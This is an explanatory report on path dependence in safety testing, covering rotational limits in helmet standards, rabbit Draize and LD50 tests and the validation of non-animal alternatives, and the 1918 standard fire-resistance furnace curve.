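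Defenders of the American standards usually argue that nobody knows where to set a limit on rotation. BHSI, which wants better helmets, says there is still no generally accepted level of rotation that causes concussion or catastrophic brain injury. Some researchers doubt that concussion has a threshold. BHSI adds that many laboratories lack the equipment for rotational tests, that those with it struggle to get consistent results, and that nobody knows for sure whether a rotational requirement would reduce injuries. A badly chosen limit could also lead manufacturers to sacrifice some protection against direct blows.

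But the straight-line limits never had such a firm basis either, so defending the current tests this way means holding a new limit to a higher standard than regulators applied to the old ones. The 300 g limit came from cadaver results and a rounded safety margin, and experts still disagree about the risk at lower readings. TRL puts the risk of death at 200 g at only 2.1 percent, while BHSI says that death "may be associated with 200 g's". The time limits in FMVSS 218 have even weaker support. An official at the US Department of Transportation told BHSI in 1989 that they were based on Wayne State research, but Voigt Hodgson of Wayne State said the same year that he was not confident the data supported the published curves for blows of different durations.

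The complaint about inconsistent results is also weaker than it sounds, at least within one laboratory. When Bland and colleagues repeated their tests, the two readings differed by an average of 3.9 percent for rotational velocity and 4.6 percent for linear acceleration, which regulators already use, so rotation was no harder to measure consistently. Agreement between laboratories is harder to achieve, and results from one laboratory can't demonstrate it.

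A regulator can base a pass mark on what good, affordable helmets already achieve, rather than on an injury threshold. ASTM did not need a new theory of brain injury to lower the limit in its main bicycle helmet standard from 300 to 275 g in 2024, and BHSI's *The Helmet Update* (2026) reports the same change in three more standards. BHSI says that cheap existing technology can keep readings below 150 g. In Bendig and Wietholter's tests of four motorcycle helmet models, the average peaks ranged from 83 to 199 g, so even the worst was only about half the permitted 400 g. A limit this loose excludes very poor helmets but gives manufacturers no reason to improve ordinary ones.

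The UN working party on motorcycle helmets went ahead with oblique testing without waiting for certainty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Document Number GRSP/2019/25* records the French expert's request for better monitoring of the oblique results, so that regulators could use them to set the requirements of the next version. ASTM's F3555-22 standard describes how to measure rotation but leaves the pass mark to the standard for each sport, according to a summary of the document. Either approach lets laboratories gain experience and collect data before anyone agrees on a threshold.

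### Ratings before rules

Rating schemes can avoid the threshold problem because they only need to show that one helmet is better than another. Britain's Department for Transport launched SHARP, a star rating for motorcycle helmets, in 2007, more than 13 years before ECE 22.06 took effect. SHARP drops helmets onto flat and kerb-shaped anvils and also uses an oblique apparatus from the older ECE 22.05 standard. That standard's oblique test measured forces on the helmet's surface instead of the head's rotation.

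In the research behind the scheme, TRL cites a European project, COST 327, which proposed raising the straight-impact speed from 7.5 to 8.5 metres per second, increasing the energy by about 30 percent. The project estimated that helmets with 24 percent more protection could move about 20 percent of the most severe casualties to a less severe grade. A British prototype improved protection by more than 60 percent in both straight and oblique impacts, so manufacturers could have built better helmets than the legal test required.

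SHARP's tests were not perfectly repeatable when it adopted them. SHARP's *Motorcycle Helmets Test and Assessment Protocol Prove Out Final Report* describes a trial of five helmet models, three of which were tested again. Two gave similar results, but the estimated number of deaths for the third changed by more than a quarter of the range between the best and worst helmets. An error that large could change a helmet's star rating but, as with car ratings, would not make the helmet illegal.

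Ratings also avoid a legal obstacle. According to BHSI, a manufacturer with a safer helmet has to put the same protection in all its models or face lawsuits from people injured in the others, and its lawyers won't let it advertise the helmet as better at preventing injury. A university can publish the comparison instead. Virginia Tech did this for football and hockey helmets before extending the method to bicycle helmets, and shoppers can now use its scores to choose between helmets that all carry the same CPSC label.

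American regulators have not followed, though they have had plenty of time. Randy Swart, BHSI's director, suggested a rotational test to CPSC before it issued the 1998 rule. CPSC replied that it was important to review the research periodically, but the rule still has no such test. In 2015 NHTSA proposed changes to the motorcycle helmet standard that dealt with definitions, screening and compliance, but it has since withdrawn them. In its 2026 study, NHTSA tried six kinds of helmet test, four of them based on foreign or voluntary standards, but none of the six measured the head's rotation.

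The case that lock-in explains the lack of a rotation test is fairly good but incomplete. The flaw is well documented, and a regulator starting today would probably include an oblique test, as the UN did. But Lloyd's criticism leaves some doubt about whether the available oblique tests are good enough. The 300 g limit is a clearer example of lock-in. CPSC could lower it without buying a new rig or settling any argument about necks, and ASTM has already lowered its own. The benefit would be small, and the change would cost reputable manufacturers almost nothing, because they don't sell helmets close to the limit.

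## How can a new toxicity test beat the animal test it is judged by?

Toxicologists with a new test for chemicals have usually had to show that its results match the old test's, whereas helmet researchers can argue for an oblique test without matching the results of the guided drop. Regulators treat the established animal test as the reference method, so they count each disagreement as the new test's error. But repeated runs of the animal test often give different results.

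### The LD50 and the Draize tests

The LD50 is the dose that kills half the animals given it. J. W. Trevan, a British pharmacologist, introduced it in 1927 to measure medicines such as digitalis and insulin, whose strength varied from batch to batch. Earlier researchers had looked for the smallest deadly dose, but that dose depended on how weak the weakest animal was.

In the classic test, a laboratory gives groups of rats or mice different doses, counts the deaths over about two weeks and fits a curve to estimate the dose that would kill half the animals. Suppose 2 of 10 rats die at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and 8 of 10 die at 200. Toxicologists work with the logarithm of the dose, so the estimate falls halfway between the two doses on that scale, at the square root of 100 × 200, or about 141 milligrams per kilogram.

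Regulators later used the LD50 to sort chemicals into hazard classes for warning labels. This requires only a range, not the precise figure needed for a batch of digitalis. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless adopted the classic test as Guideline 401 in 1981. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement, a safety study that follows an OECD guideline in one member country is accepted in the others, so companies that sell worldwide have good reason to use these tests.

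John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published their eye and skin tests in 1944. Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2017), in *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits*, give a detailed history of the eye test, though Menk Prinsen helped develop its rival and is hardly neutral. A technician pulls out a rabbit's lower eyelid, puts 0.1 millilitres of the substance into the pocket, holds the lids together for a second and lets the animal go. The other eye serves as a control. An observer scores the damage after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and then at intervals for up to three weeks:

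| What the observer scores | Range | Meaning of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness of the cornea | 0–4 | The iris is invisible |
| Damage to the iris | 0–2 | No reaction to light, bleeding or gross destruction |
| Redness of the conjunctiva | 0–3 | Diffuse "beefy red" |
| Swelling of the conjunctiva | 0–4 | Lids at least half closed |

A United Nations system uses the scores to place a chemical in Category 1 (serious damage), Category 2 (reversible irritation) or no category. A single judgment can decide the result. If two of three rabbits score 2 for redness on each of the first three days, the chemical is classed as an irritant. If the observer scores one of those six readings as 1 instead, and the third rabbit's scores are no higher than that rabbit's, the chemical needs no label.

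The FDA adopted the eye test in 1961, and in 1964 it issued a book of pictures to make the scoring more consistent. The OECD adopted the test as Guideline 405 in 1981, and the European Community adopted it in 1984. Yet Draize's 14-page paper devoted one sentence to the eye procedure and mentioned only liquids, solutions and ointments. Regulators applied the test to powders too, which can stay trapped under the eyelid. Until 2002, the OECD guideline required laboratories to leave the eye unrinsed for 24 hours.

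For the skin test, a laboratory shaves a rabbit and keeps the substance on its skin for at least four hours. Rooney, Choksi and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Rabbit Skin Irritation Assay*, explain how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines the scores for redness and swelling, each of which runs from 0 to 4:

$$\text{Index}=\frac{\text{sum of redness scores}+\text{sum of swelling scores}}{\text{number of readings}\times\text{number of rabbits}}$$

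An index of up to 2.0 means a substance is a non-irritant, 2.1 to 5.0 a mild irritant, and anything higher a moderate irritant. Substances that destroy the skin go into a separate corrosive category. If three rabbits each have a redness score of 2 and no swelling at all four readings, the index is 24/12, or 2.0. One extra point at one reading raises the index to 2.1, and a pesticide's label must then include an instruction to wear waterproof gloves.

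### How often does a second test agree?

The best-known evidence against the Draize tests comes from Weil and Scala's *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability* (1971), which compared rabbit results from different laboratories. According to Prinsen and colleagues, six rabbits that received 95 percent alcohol in one laboratory had total eye scores after 72 hours of 2, 9, 15, 22, 38 and 110, the highest possible score. Across 24 laboratories, the median score for the same liquid ranged from 0 to 42. Weil and Scala advised against making the test a standard procedure in any new regulations, but the OECD did so ten years later.

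Subjective scoring alone can't explain scores that range from 2 to 110. Prinsen and colleagues also blame infections, differences in how long the substance stays in the eye, and the rabbits' behaviour, since some scratch at the eye and others sit still.

*Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) used the safety files that companies submit under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Among 491 substances with at least two usable results, a negative result had a 94 percent chance of being negative again, and a severe one had a 73 percent chance of being severe again. After a mild or moderate result, the most likely second result was "non-irritant". This is partly expected, because most chemicals don't irritate the eye, so a false positive will usually be followed by a negative. But it also means that one mild or moderate result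 is weak evidence of irritation.

Another method makes the eye test look better. In *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2014) pooled the rabbit data from tests that had ended in the same category, drew three rabbits at random and checked whether they would give that category again. For solids, at least 8 percent of Category 1 results could equally have been Category 2, and about 13 percent of Category 2 results could have been negative. These figures are probably too low, because the rabbits were already sorted by the original result, so the method can't detect a study that put a chemical in the wrong category altogether.

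The skin test has a similar weakness in the middle of the scale. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* (2021), the full version of Rooney's study, covers 2,624 tests of 990 substances, each tested at least twice. A substance rated mild or moderate in one test had less than a 50 percent chance of getting the same rating in another. This matters to farm workers because American pesticide labels require coveralls for a moderate irritant but only a long-sleeved shirt and long trousers for a mild one. The results were more consistent when the researchers combined the ratings into two groups, corrosive with moderate and mild with harmless.

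*Variability of In Vivo Toxicology Studies* (Oyetade, Karmaus and colleagues, 2023) also reports substantial variability in LD50 results. It adds that the OECD's animal guidelines generally lacked the comprehensive validation studies that newer cell-based tests have had to go through.

### Why a perfect test can fail

Validation by concordance means running a new test on chemicals that already have animal results and counting how often the results match. ECVAM in the European Commission, ICCVAM in the US government and JaCVAM in Japan organise or review such studies, and the OECD decides whether to adopt the test as a guideline.

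Suppose that a chemical either irritates the eye or doesn't, and that each run of the animal test is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

Two runs of the animal test therefore agree 68 percent of the time. A perfect new test agrees with a single animal run only when that run is right, which is 80 percent of the time. If regulators demand 90 percent agreement, they will reject the perfect test.

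More generally, if the new test is right with probability $q$ and its errors are also independent, its agreement with one animal run is

$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$$

| True accuracy of the new test | Agreement with one animal run |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

To reach 90 percent agreement on average, the new test would have to be right 117 percent of the time, which is impossible. In a study of 60 chemicals, even a perfect test would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing by luck. The noise in the animal results also makes good tests hard to tell apart, because raising true accuracy from 80 to 100 percent raises agreement by only 12 points.

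A worse test could pass more easily than a better one if it shared the animal test's errors. Rabbits, unlike people, have a third eyelid, which quickly wipes away substances that don't mix with tears. A new test that gave the same misleadingly mild results for these substances would score better than one that correctly predicted their effect on a human eye.

Repeating the animal test would reduce random errors. Under the same assumptions, the majority result of five runs is right 94 percent of the time, so a perfect new test could then meet the 90 percent rule. But five runs could take 15 rabbits per chemical, and people want to abolish the animal test because it hurts rabbits. Extra runs also can't correct an error that every rabbit shares.

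The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, but real data show a similar limit. Prinsen and colleagues cite a 1996 computer simulation in which variation in the rabbit scores alone limited the correlation with a perfectly repeatable new test to between 0.65 and 0.80 for milder substances. The limit is much higher for harmless chemicals, whose rabbit results usually repeat. New tests are therefore likely to be accepted for clearly harmless and clearly dangerous chemicals long before the ones in between, as happened with the isolated eye test.

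### The isolated eye test

In 1981 Burton and his colleagues published a way to test chemicals on eyes taken from dead rabbits. A saline drip keeps the eye in good condition, and a microscope shows how much the cornea swells and clouds. Prinsen and a colleague tried the method on 34 substances in 1985. A European pilot study then tested 21 chemicals in three laboratories and found that the results were consistent and generally matched the grades from live rabbits. Its organisers thought the study was too small for firm conclusions and asked for a larger one.

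The Dutch researchers meanwhile looked for eyes from slaughterhouses, to avoid killing rabbits for the test. A pig's cornea is closer in thickness to a human one, but they chose the chicken's, which is about as thick as a rabbit's. Chicken eyes were also easier to collect and suited their microscope. But Prinsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test needed an eye that matched the rabbit's rather than the human's, because it had to reproduce the Draize results to win acceptance.

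The larger study, which the European Commission and the British Home Office began in 1992, compared nine new methods on 60 chemicals. None predicted the rabbit results well, and the best overall correlations were between 0.34 and 0.55. One cause was that the organisers reduced each rabbit result to a single score and counted anything above 59 as severe, which isn't how regulators classify chemicals. Eight chemicals that scored below 59 were severe irritants under the regulators' criteria, often because they caused moderate damage that lasted.

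Prinsen published an account of this problem in 1999, and the American body ICCVAM began a new review in 2004. That review used the regulatory categories this time but still treated each rabbit result as correct. In one test of 1-naphthaleneacetic acid, five rabbits recovered normally, but the sixth got much worse after the first week, probably from an infection. That rabbit's result put the chemical in Category 1. The chicken eye test put it in Category 2, as the early effects in all six rabbits would have.

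ICCVAM had legitimate concerns about the chicken eye test. Depending on the classification system, it missed between 6 of 13 and 7 of 10 severely irritating solids. Those samples are small, and some of the rabbit results were doubtful, but a regulator could hardly ignore the misses. In 2006 ICCVAM supported the test only as a screen for severe irritants, and the OECD adopted it for that purpose as Guideline 438 in 2009. Chemicals that the test didn't identify as severe irritants were still tested on rabbits.

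The chicken eye test was not adopted for identifying harmless chemicals until 2013. One obstacle was a ship's paint that the test had classified as harmless but that stuck to one rabbit's cornea. OECD experts reviewed the doubtful cases and accepted that the Draize rabbit test had no standard length of exposure, limited reproducibility and subjective scores. After the review, the share of irritants that the chicken eye test classified as harmless fell from 6 to 1 percent, although it still classified a third of harmless chemicals as irritants. A review that concentrates on disagreements between two tests can make the new one look better than it is, because cases where both are wrong in the same way go unexamined.

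So regulators took 32 years after Burton's paper to accept the isolated eye test at both ends of the irritancy scale, and chemicals in the middle were still tested on rabbits. This partial approval spared many animals, since about 80 percent of the chemicals that laboratories test are non-irritants. The delay was partly lock-in, because regulators tolerated errors in the rabbit test that they would not have accepted in a new test. But the early validation studies were also small or badly designed, and the chicken eye test had weaknesses.

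### Better ways to judge a new test

Some toxicologists want to judge new tests by how well they represent people, rather than by how closely they match the rabbit test. *Human-relevant approaches to assess eye corrosion/irritation potential of agrochemical formulations* (2021) calls one-to-one agreement with the rabbit test neither feasible nor scientifically justified. The Draize test puts 100 microlitres under a rabbit's eyelid, but the pocket under a human eyelid holds at most about 25. A human eye also expels more than 80 percent of a substance in under two minutes, even without washing. In *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (2024), Raabe, Costin and colleagues apply the same approach to the rabbit skin test, which many agencies still require for pesticides. Their team includes EPA scientists, so the argument has support inside a regulator.

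Judging a new test by its resemblance to human tissue avoids relying on the noisy animal test, but leaves little to check the new test against, because nobody can deliberately put corrosive chemicals into people's eyes. The resemblance is a good reason to expect accurate results, but it can't show how often they will be accurate.

Another solution is to exclude unreliable results from the animal data used to judge new tests. Cosmetics Europe, the industry's trade association, compiled 681 rabbit eye studies and marked the results that researchers should not use for this purpose. These include results for three liquids that were placed in Category 1 only because one rabbit in six still had slight redness or swelling after 21 days. This removes some of the noise, but curators must be careful not to remove chemicals that are simply hard to classify.

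The OECD has made the most progress with defined approaches, which combine several tests using a fixed rule that leaves no room for expert judgment. OECD's *Supporting Document for Evaluation and Review of Draft Guideline* describes one for solids:

1. The laboratory puts the chemical on a layer of human cornea-like tissue. If more than half of the tissue survives, the chemical needs no label.
2. Otherwise, the laboratory tests it on a cow's cornea. If the cornea becomes very cloudy or lets through a lot of dye, the chemical goes into Category 1.
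3. Any remaining chemical goes into Category 2.

The experts set the required agreement with the rabbit separately for each category, at levels that allow for the rabbit's own variability:

| Category from the rabbit test | Solids tested | Agreement required | Agreement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 31 | 75% | 77.4% |
| Category 2 | 18 | 50% | 52.3% |
| No category | 60 | 70% | 70.0% |

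A pass mark of 50 percent is higher than the 33 percent that guessing among three categories would give, and the rabbit test itself often does no better than 50 percent in this range. The experts were much stricter about dangerous errors, allowing the method to rate no more than 5 percent of Category 1 chemicals as harmless. It rated none of the 31 as harmless. The results are a little less impressive than they look, because the developers had used 71 of the 109 solids to design the rule.

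The OECD first adopted defined approaches for eye damage in 2022, in Guideline 467, which applied to liquids. *Test No. 467* now also covers solids and surfactants, the cleaning agents in detergents. ICAPO (2025), which represents animal protection groups at the OECD, dates the surfactant extension to June 2025. The European Union cites the guideline in a 2025 regulation that updates its official test methods. For the chemicals the guideline covers, laboratories can now identify Category 2 without using rabbits, more than forty years after Burton's paper.

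The categories used to label irritants can keep an animal test in use, as the rabbit skin test shows. Prinsen and colleagues write that other methods have fully replaced it since 2010, but the 2021 skin study finds no complete replacement for every regulatory use. Both can be right, because the cell-based tests can't identify mild irritants, which the United States labels but some countries don't. American rules therefore still call for the rabbit test to identify mild irritants, even though repeat tests of the same substance often disagree on that classification.

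### Deleting the LD50 and banning cosmetics tests

The OECD has removed the classic LD50 test from its guidelines but still includes the rabbit eye test. By 2001 it had three alternatives to the LD50 test, all of which need far fewer animals. In the fixed dose procedure, the laboratory looks for clear signs of poisoning instead of deaths. In the acute toxic class method, it doses a few animals at a time until it can assign a hazard class. In the up-and-down procedure, it doses one animal at a time, lowering the dose after a death and raising it after a survival.

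The OECD deleted Guideline 401 in December 2002. This mattered because, under Mutual Acceptance of Data, a laboratory could keep using the old guideline as long as it existed and expect every member country to accept the results. The replacements also had an easier task than the chicken eye test. They still used live animals, so nobody could object that they missed effects on a whole body, and they gave regulators the hazard class that labels required.

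The EU took a more radical approach to cosmetics by banning animal tests, on finished products in 2004 and on ingredients in 2009. It also banned the sale of cosmetics containing ingredients newly tested on animals, with exceptions until March 2013 for the effects that were hardest to test in other ways. The European Commission let the last deadline stand even though some of the replacements were not ready. Companies could no longer keep using the rabbit test until a new test matched it.

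The ban gave the industry a strong reason to pay for new tests. Cosmetics Europe began work on the defined approach for solids, and L'Oréal finished it and was its only backer. Public pressure had started such spending earlier. In April 1980 the campaigner Henry Spira bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to ask how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake", and within a year Revlon had given $750,000 for research into alternatives.

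The ban did not end animal testing of chemicals in general. Luechtefeld and colleagues report that in 2016 REACH guidance still recommended the Draize eye test for substances that a company made or imported in quantities above 10 tonnes a year.

### What cell tests miss

Regulators have good reasons not to abolish every animal test at once. An isolated eye can't heal, so it can't directly show whether damage would last, which is part of what distinguishes Category 1 from Category 2. Most cornea-like tissues reproduce only the outer layer of the cornea. Cells in a dish have no liver to turn a harmless chemical into a poisonous one, and no immune system or developing foetus.

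These gaps matter most for harm that builds up over months or affects reproduction. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) calls replacing animal tests for such harm highly challenging, because cell and computer methods provide different information from a study of whole animals. Regulators will have to combine many partial results and decide whether they show that a chemical is safe enough. For skin allergy, by contrast, scientists understand the biology well, and a fixed combination of non-animal tests can already supply the information needed.

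The rabbit test also tends to err on the side of safety. The OECD's first eye guideline, in 1981, warned that albino rabbits are more sensitive than people to most irritants. A more accurate test might remove unnecessary warning labels from some chemicals, but it would also remove a safety margin that regulators have come to rely on, though they never chose it. The margin matters because a corrosive chemical wrongly classed as harmless could blind someone, whereas one wrongly classed as an irritant only has to carry a warning.

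### Policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, EPA set a goal of ending its requests and funding for studies on mammals by 2035. In January 2026, it recommitted to eliminating animal testing, saying that the Biden administration had halted the phase-out. In the accompanying memo, EPA (2026) estimates that it spared 1,600 mice and rats by using other methods in its 2025 cancer evaluations of two phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. In June, EPA (2026) expanded its list of alternative methods for the first time in five years. *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (Borst, 2026) reports that scientists consider the new tests cheaper but more limited.

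EPA has also agreed to let pesticide makers calculate the toxicity of a mixture instead of feeding it to animals, according to Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Physicians Committee Secures Policy Change to End Animal Testing* (2026). The formula is

$$\frac{100}{T_{\text{mix}}}=\sum_i\frac{C_i}{T_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the percentage of each ingredient and $T_i$ is its toxicity value, usually an LD50. If a product contains 20 percent of an ingredient with an LD50 of 500 milligrams per kilogram and the rest is harmless, the estimate for the product is 2,500. The calculation needs no new animals, but it relies on old animal results for the ingredients and assumes that they don't make one another more toxic.

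FDA (2026) issued a rule in September clarifying that companies can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before giving it to people. The rule does not prohibit animal tests.

The European Commission published its roadmap in June 2026, after a citizens' petition against cosmetics testing. The roadmap covers 15 areas of law and promises to phase out animal tests for chemical safety "at the earliest opportunity". The Commission admits that progress has been too slow. Laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for regulatory tests between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 percent of them to assess chemical safety.

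The roadmap requires non-animal methods to protect people as well as current tests do. This condition is sensible, but a very good new test could fail it if regulators measure protection by agreement with past animal results. The Commission plans to lead a revision of Guidance Document 34, the OECD's guidance on validation. The revision could let regulators accept a test based on other evidence.

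## Why are buildings still tested against a 1918 fire curve?

A new chemical test usually has to match the results of tests on rabbits. A new fire test faces a different obstacle, because the old test defines the unit of measurement. Building codes require walls and floors to have one or two hours of "fire resistance", measured in a standard furnace.

### Inside the furnace

To test a wall, a laboratory builds a large sample into one side of a furnace. A floor goes on top. If the sample is meant to carry weight, technicians load it. They then light the burners and raise the temperature along a fixed curve until the sample fails or they end the test. SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing*, a guide from the British steel industry, describes three ways to fail:

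- **Load-bearing capacity:** the sample collapses, or bends too far and too fast.
- **Integrity:** flames or hot gases get through, for example by igniting a cotton pad held near a crack.
- **Insulation:** the far side warms by more than 140°C on average, or by more than 180°C at any point.

A column has to meet only the first criterion, while a floor between two fire compartments has to meet all three. A floor is rated at two hours if its sample met all three for 120 minutes in the furnace. In a real fire, the same floor might last much longer or fail sooner.

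The international standard, ISO 834, sets the furnace temperature by a formula:

$$T = 20 + 345\log_{10}(8t+1)$$

where $T$ is in degrees Celsius and $t$ is the time in minutes.

| Time | Furnace temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 576°C |
| 30 minutes | 842°C |
| 60 minutes | 945°C |
| 120 minutes | 1,049°C |
| 240 minutes | 1,153°C |

After the first few minutes, the temperature rises by about 104°C each time the elapsed time doubles, and it never falls. The American standard, ASTM E119, has its own similar curve, which reaches 927°C after an hour and rises by 41.7°C per hour after the second hour.

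Two furnaces can follow the same curve and still heat their samples differently if their temperature sensors differ. A sensor behind a metal plate warms up more slowly than a small bead sensor, so the burners use more fuel to keep its reading on the curve, and the sample gets more heat. European standards writers chose the plate in the late 1990s to make their furnaces equally severe. ISO 834 also specifies it, but ASTM E119 does not, so two-hour tests under the two standards may not be equally severe.

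### How a committee drew the curve

Fire resistance testing began in Europe in the 1880s and reached the United States in the 1890s, but it became systematic only from 1899. In the early 1890s, American manufacturers were selling rival "fireproof" floors, and architects had no agreed way to choose between them. *The Historical Narrative of the Standard Temperature–Time Heating Curve for Structures* (Gales, Chorlton and Jeanneret, 2020) describes how one firm of architects in Denver compared three terracotta floors. The firm heated them over coal fires that peaked at around 815°C and ranked them by how long they took to collapse.

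This worked as a ranking, but engineers who wanted a general standard disagreed about how hot and how long the fire should be:

| Proposal | Temperature | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sylvanus Reed, 1896: houses and offices | 371°C | 30 minutes |
| Reed: shops | 648°C | 1 hour |
| Reed: warehouses | 1,371°C | 6 hours |
| Gus Henning, New York, 1896 | about 1,093°C | over 5 hours |
| Ira Woolson and Rudolph Miller, New York, 1902 | 927°C on average | 4 hours |
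| Edwin Sachs, London, 1903 | 816°C or 982°C, by class | 45 minutes to 4 hours |

Reed's idea of matching the test to the building's contents now looks the most modern, although he never explained how he chose his temperatures. Henning objected to the milder New York test, and in a letter to the New York Times he called tests at 927°C "shams and frauds".

The 927°C figure had a weak basis. Woolson, an engineer at Columbia University, used it because the New York building code gave it as the approximate temperature of a burning building. According to Babrauskas and Williamson's *The Historical Basis of Fire Resistance Testing*, the code gave that figure because an earlier engineer had run his fire tests at that temperature.

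ASTM's first fire standard, in 1907, required laboratories to keep a floor at an average of at least 927°C for four hours. It didn't specify how quickly the furnace should heat up, so the rate could differ between laboratories. In 1916 and 1917, delegates from ASTM, the insurers, the engineering societies and the main laboratories met to fix this. They looked at about a dozen temperature records from earlier tests and drew an idealised curve from them. William Robinson, who ran fire testing at Underwriters Laboratories, insisted on a faster rise in the first ten minutes because he thought fires in some buildings might grow that quickly. None of the delegates knew how hot real building fires became. Europeans had already burned some buildings to measure this, but Babrauskas and Williamson write that the committee didn't know of their work.

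Woolson, who led the effort, warned in 1917 that the curve, once adopted, would be "pretty hard to change" (Law and Bisby, 2020, *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance*). A year later he described it as having been presented "purely as an arbitrary curve". ASTM published it in its 1918 standard. When British engineers wrote their own standard, BS 476, in 1932, they considered several curves, including an older British one, and chose the American one. BS 476 later evolved into ISO 834.

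Gales and colleagues searched digitised records from the period for an explanation of the curve's points and found none. Many engineers believe that the points mark the melting temperatures of metals, but the citations lead back to a 1963 paper that doesn't contain the claim. Gales and colleagues suspect that the committee joined up Henning's and Woolson's temperatures so that products which had passed the earlier tests would still pass the new one, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, the curve was already path dependent when the committee drew it up.

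### Turning fuel into hours

The curve sets how hot the furnace gets but not how many hours a building needs to withstand the fire. Simon Ingberg, of the US National Bureau of Standards, tried to find out by burning the contents of buildings. *Test of the Severity of Building Fires*, an account by the bureau's successor, NIST, describes the two single-storey buildings he used, one 4.9 by 9.1 metres and the other 9.1 by 18.3 metres. He filled them with office furniture, shelving and discarded records, adjusted the window openings to make the fires as fierce as possible, and measured the temperature at up to 100 points.

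Real fires heat up and then cool, so their temperatures didn't match the furnace curve. In his 1928 paper, based on ten large tests, Ingberg assumed that two fires are equally severe if the areas under their temperature curves are equal:

$$\int (T_{\text{fire}}-T_b)\,dt = \int_0^{t_e} (T_{\text{furnace}}-T_b)\,dt$$

Here $T_b$ is a baseline below which heat does little harm, and $t_e$ is the equivalent time in the furnace. By this rule, 49 kilograms of combustible material per square metre of floor was equivalent to one hour in the furnace, and 290 kilograms to seven and a half hours.

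The rule was convenient, because a regulator could survey what people kept in offices or warehouses and read off a rating. But it has no basis in physics. Take a baseline of 300°C and two invented fires, one that burns at 700°C for two hours and one at 1,100°C for one hour. Both have an area of 48,000 degree-minutes, so the rule makes each of them equivalent to about 87 minutes on the ISO curve. But the heat that a hot gas or surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

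$$\left(\frac{1{,}100+273}{700+273}\right)^4 \approx 4$$

The hotter fire radiates about four times as intensely for half as long, so it gives off twice as much radiant heat. A thin steel beam would reach a dangerous temperature much sooner in the hotter fire, while the longer one might do more damage to a thick concrete wall. Ingberg knew his rule was an approximation, and NIST maintains that nobody has found a more convenient one. Margaret Law, a leading British fire engineer, reviewed the later formulas meant to improve on it and concluded in 1997 that equivalent time "is not a useful parameter for design purposes".

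By then the law specified fire resistance in hours. A British committee used Ingberg's results in 1946 to decide that flats and offices needed one hour to survive a complete burnout of their contents. It also introduced a 30-minute rating for buildings that it did not expect to survive a burnout, to give people time to escape and firefighters a chance to intervene. The same unit now served two aims. Later changes had even less to do with fire science. Law and Bisby trace England's two-hour recommendation for buildings over 30 metres tall to a compromise between national advisers and London's district surveyors. In 2001 Scotland replaced the minutes in its guidance with "short", "medium" and "long", because people kept mistaking them for the time a building would stand.

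### What real fires do differently

Ingberg's rule is based on the amount of fuel and does not account for ventilation. A room with plenty of fuel but very little ventilation may never get hot enough to threaten the structure. The walls also matter, since heavy ones absorb more heat than light ones.

Fuel has also changed since Ingberg's wooden desks and paper records. The US Forest Service's *WOODWISE Fire Experiments Improve Mass Timber Safety* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers burned four room-sized timber compartments, each containing 798 megajoules of fuel per square metre, about as much energy as 45 kilograms of wood. With ordinary modern furnishings the fire was fully developed in 4 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for stacked wood. Ingberg's rule would give both fires the same furnace time. The difference matters most for people trying to get out, and furniture has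 its own flammability tests, but it also makes wood a doubtful substitute for the contents of a modern living room.

The furnace heats the whole face of a sample at once, but a fire in a large open-plan office may move across the floor as it uses up its fuel. Researchers at Ulster University lit one end of a bed of wood in a room 15.2 by 9.2 metres and let the fire spread. *Lateral Impact of Travelling Fires on Structural Elements in Large Compartments* (2025) reports that the fire took 81 minutes to burn out. Nine metres from the starting point, the air near the floor heated up sharply only after 52 minutes. It stayed above 900°C for about four minutes and then cooled. At the same height to either side of the burning wood, the air never reached 150°C. A furnace following the ISO curve would have been at 924°C after 52 minutes and still getting hotter.

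It is not obvious whether a travelling fire is worse for a building than one that fills the whole room. SteelConstruction.info says that travelling fires are generally less severe. Brogan's *Travelling fires pose an underestimated risk to open building spaces* reports Imperial College London research which found that they can do at least as much structural damage in spaces larger than 100 square metres. Each part of the structure is in the flames only briefly, but the fire lasts longer, and a hot beam pushes against cool neighbouring parts that a uniform fire would also have heated. Which fire does more damage probably depends on the building, which a test of one beam can't represent.

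Testing one piece at a time can also make a building look weaker than it is. At Cardington in England, researchers lit severe fires in a full-scale, eight-storey steel frame with concrete floors. Unprotected steel beams that would have failed in a furnace in under 20 minutes survived for more than an hour, because the rest of the frame and the floor slabs helped to carry the load. In 1990 a partly protected building at Broadgate in London survived a fire that should have brought it down, judging by the furnace results for its separate parts. But connections between parts can also spread a failure. Law and Bisby cite the World Trade Center towers and a car park in Gretzenbach, Switzerland, where the structure failed because of how it behaved while cooling.

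### Timber burns in the furnace too

Timber creates a problem that the 1918 committee did not address. A concrete wall gets all its heat from the furnace burners, but a timber wall burns and helps heat the furnace, so technicians have to turn the gas down to stay on the curve. In a real room, the furniture would burn as well as the wall. Engineers have known about this since they first used the curve in 1917, when bare timber columns pushed most of the tests above 927°C within half an hour, a temperature the curve should reach after an hour. Ten years later, Ingberg told an ASTM meeting that his laboratory was getting results for combustible materials, but there was no generally accepted view of what they meant.

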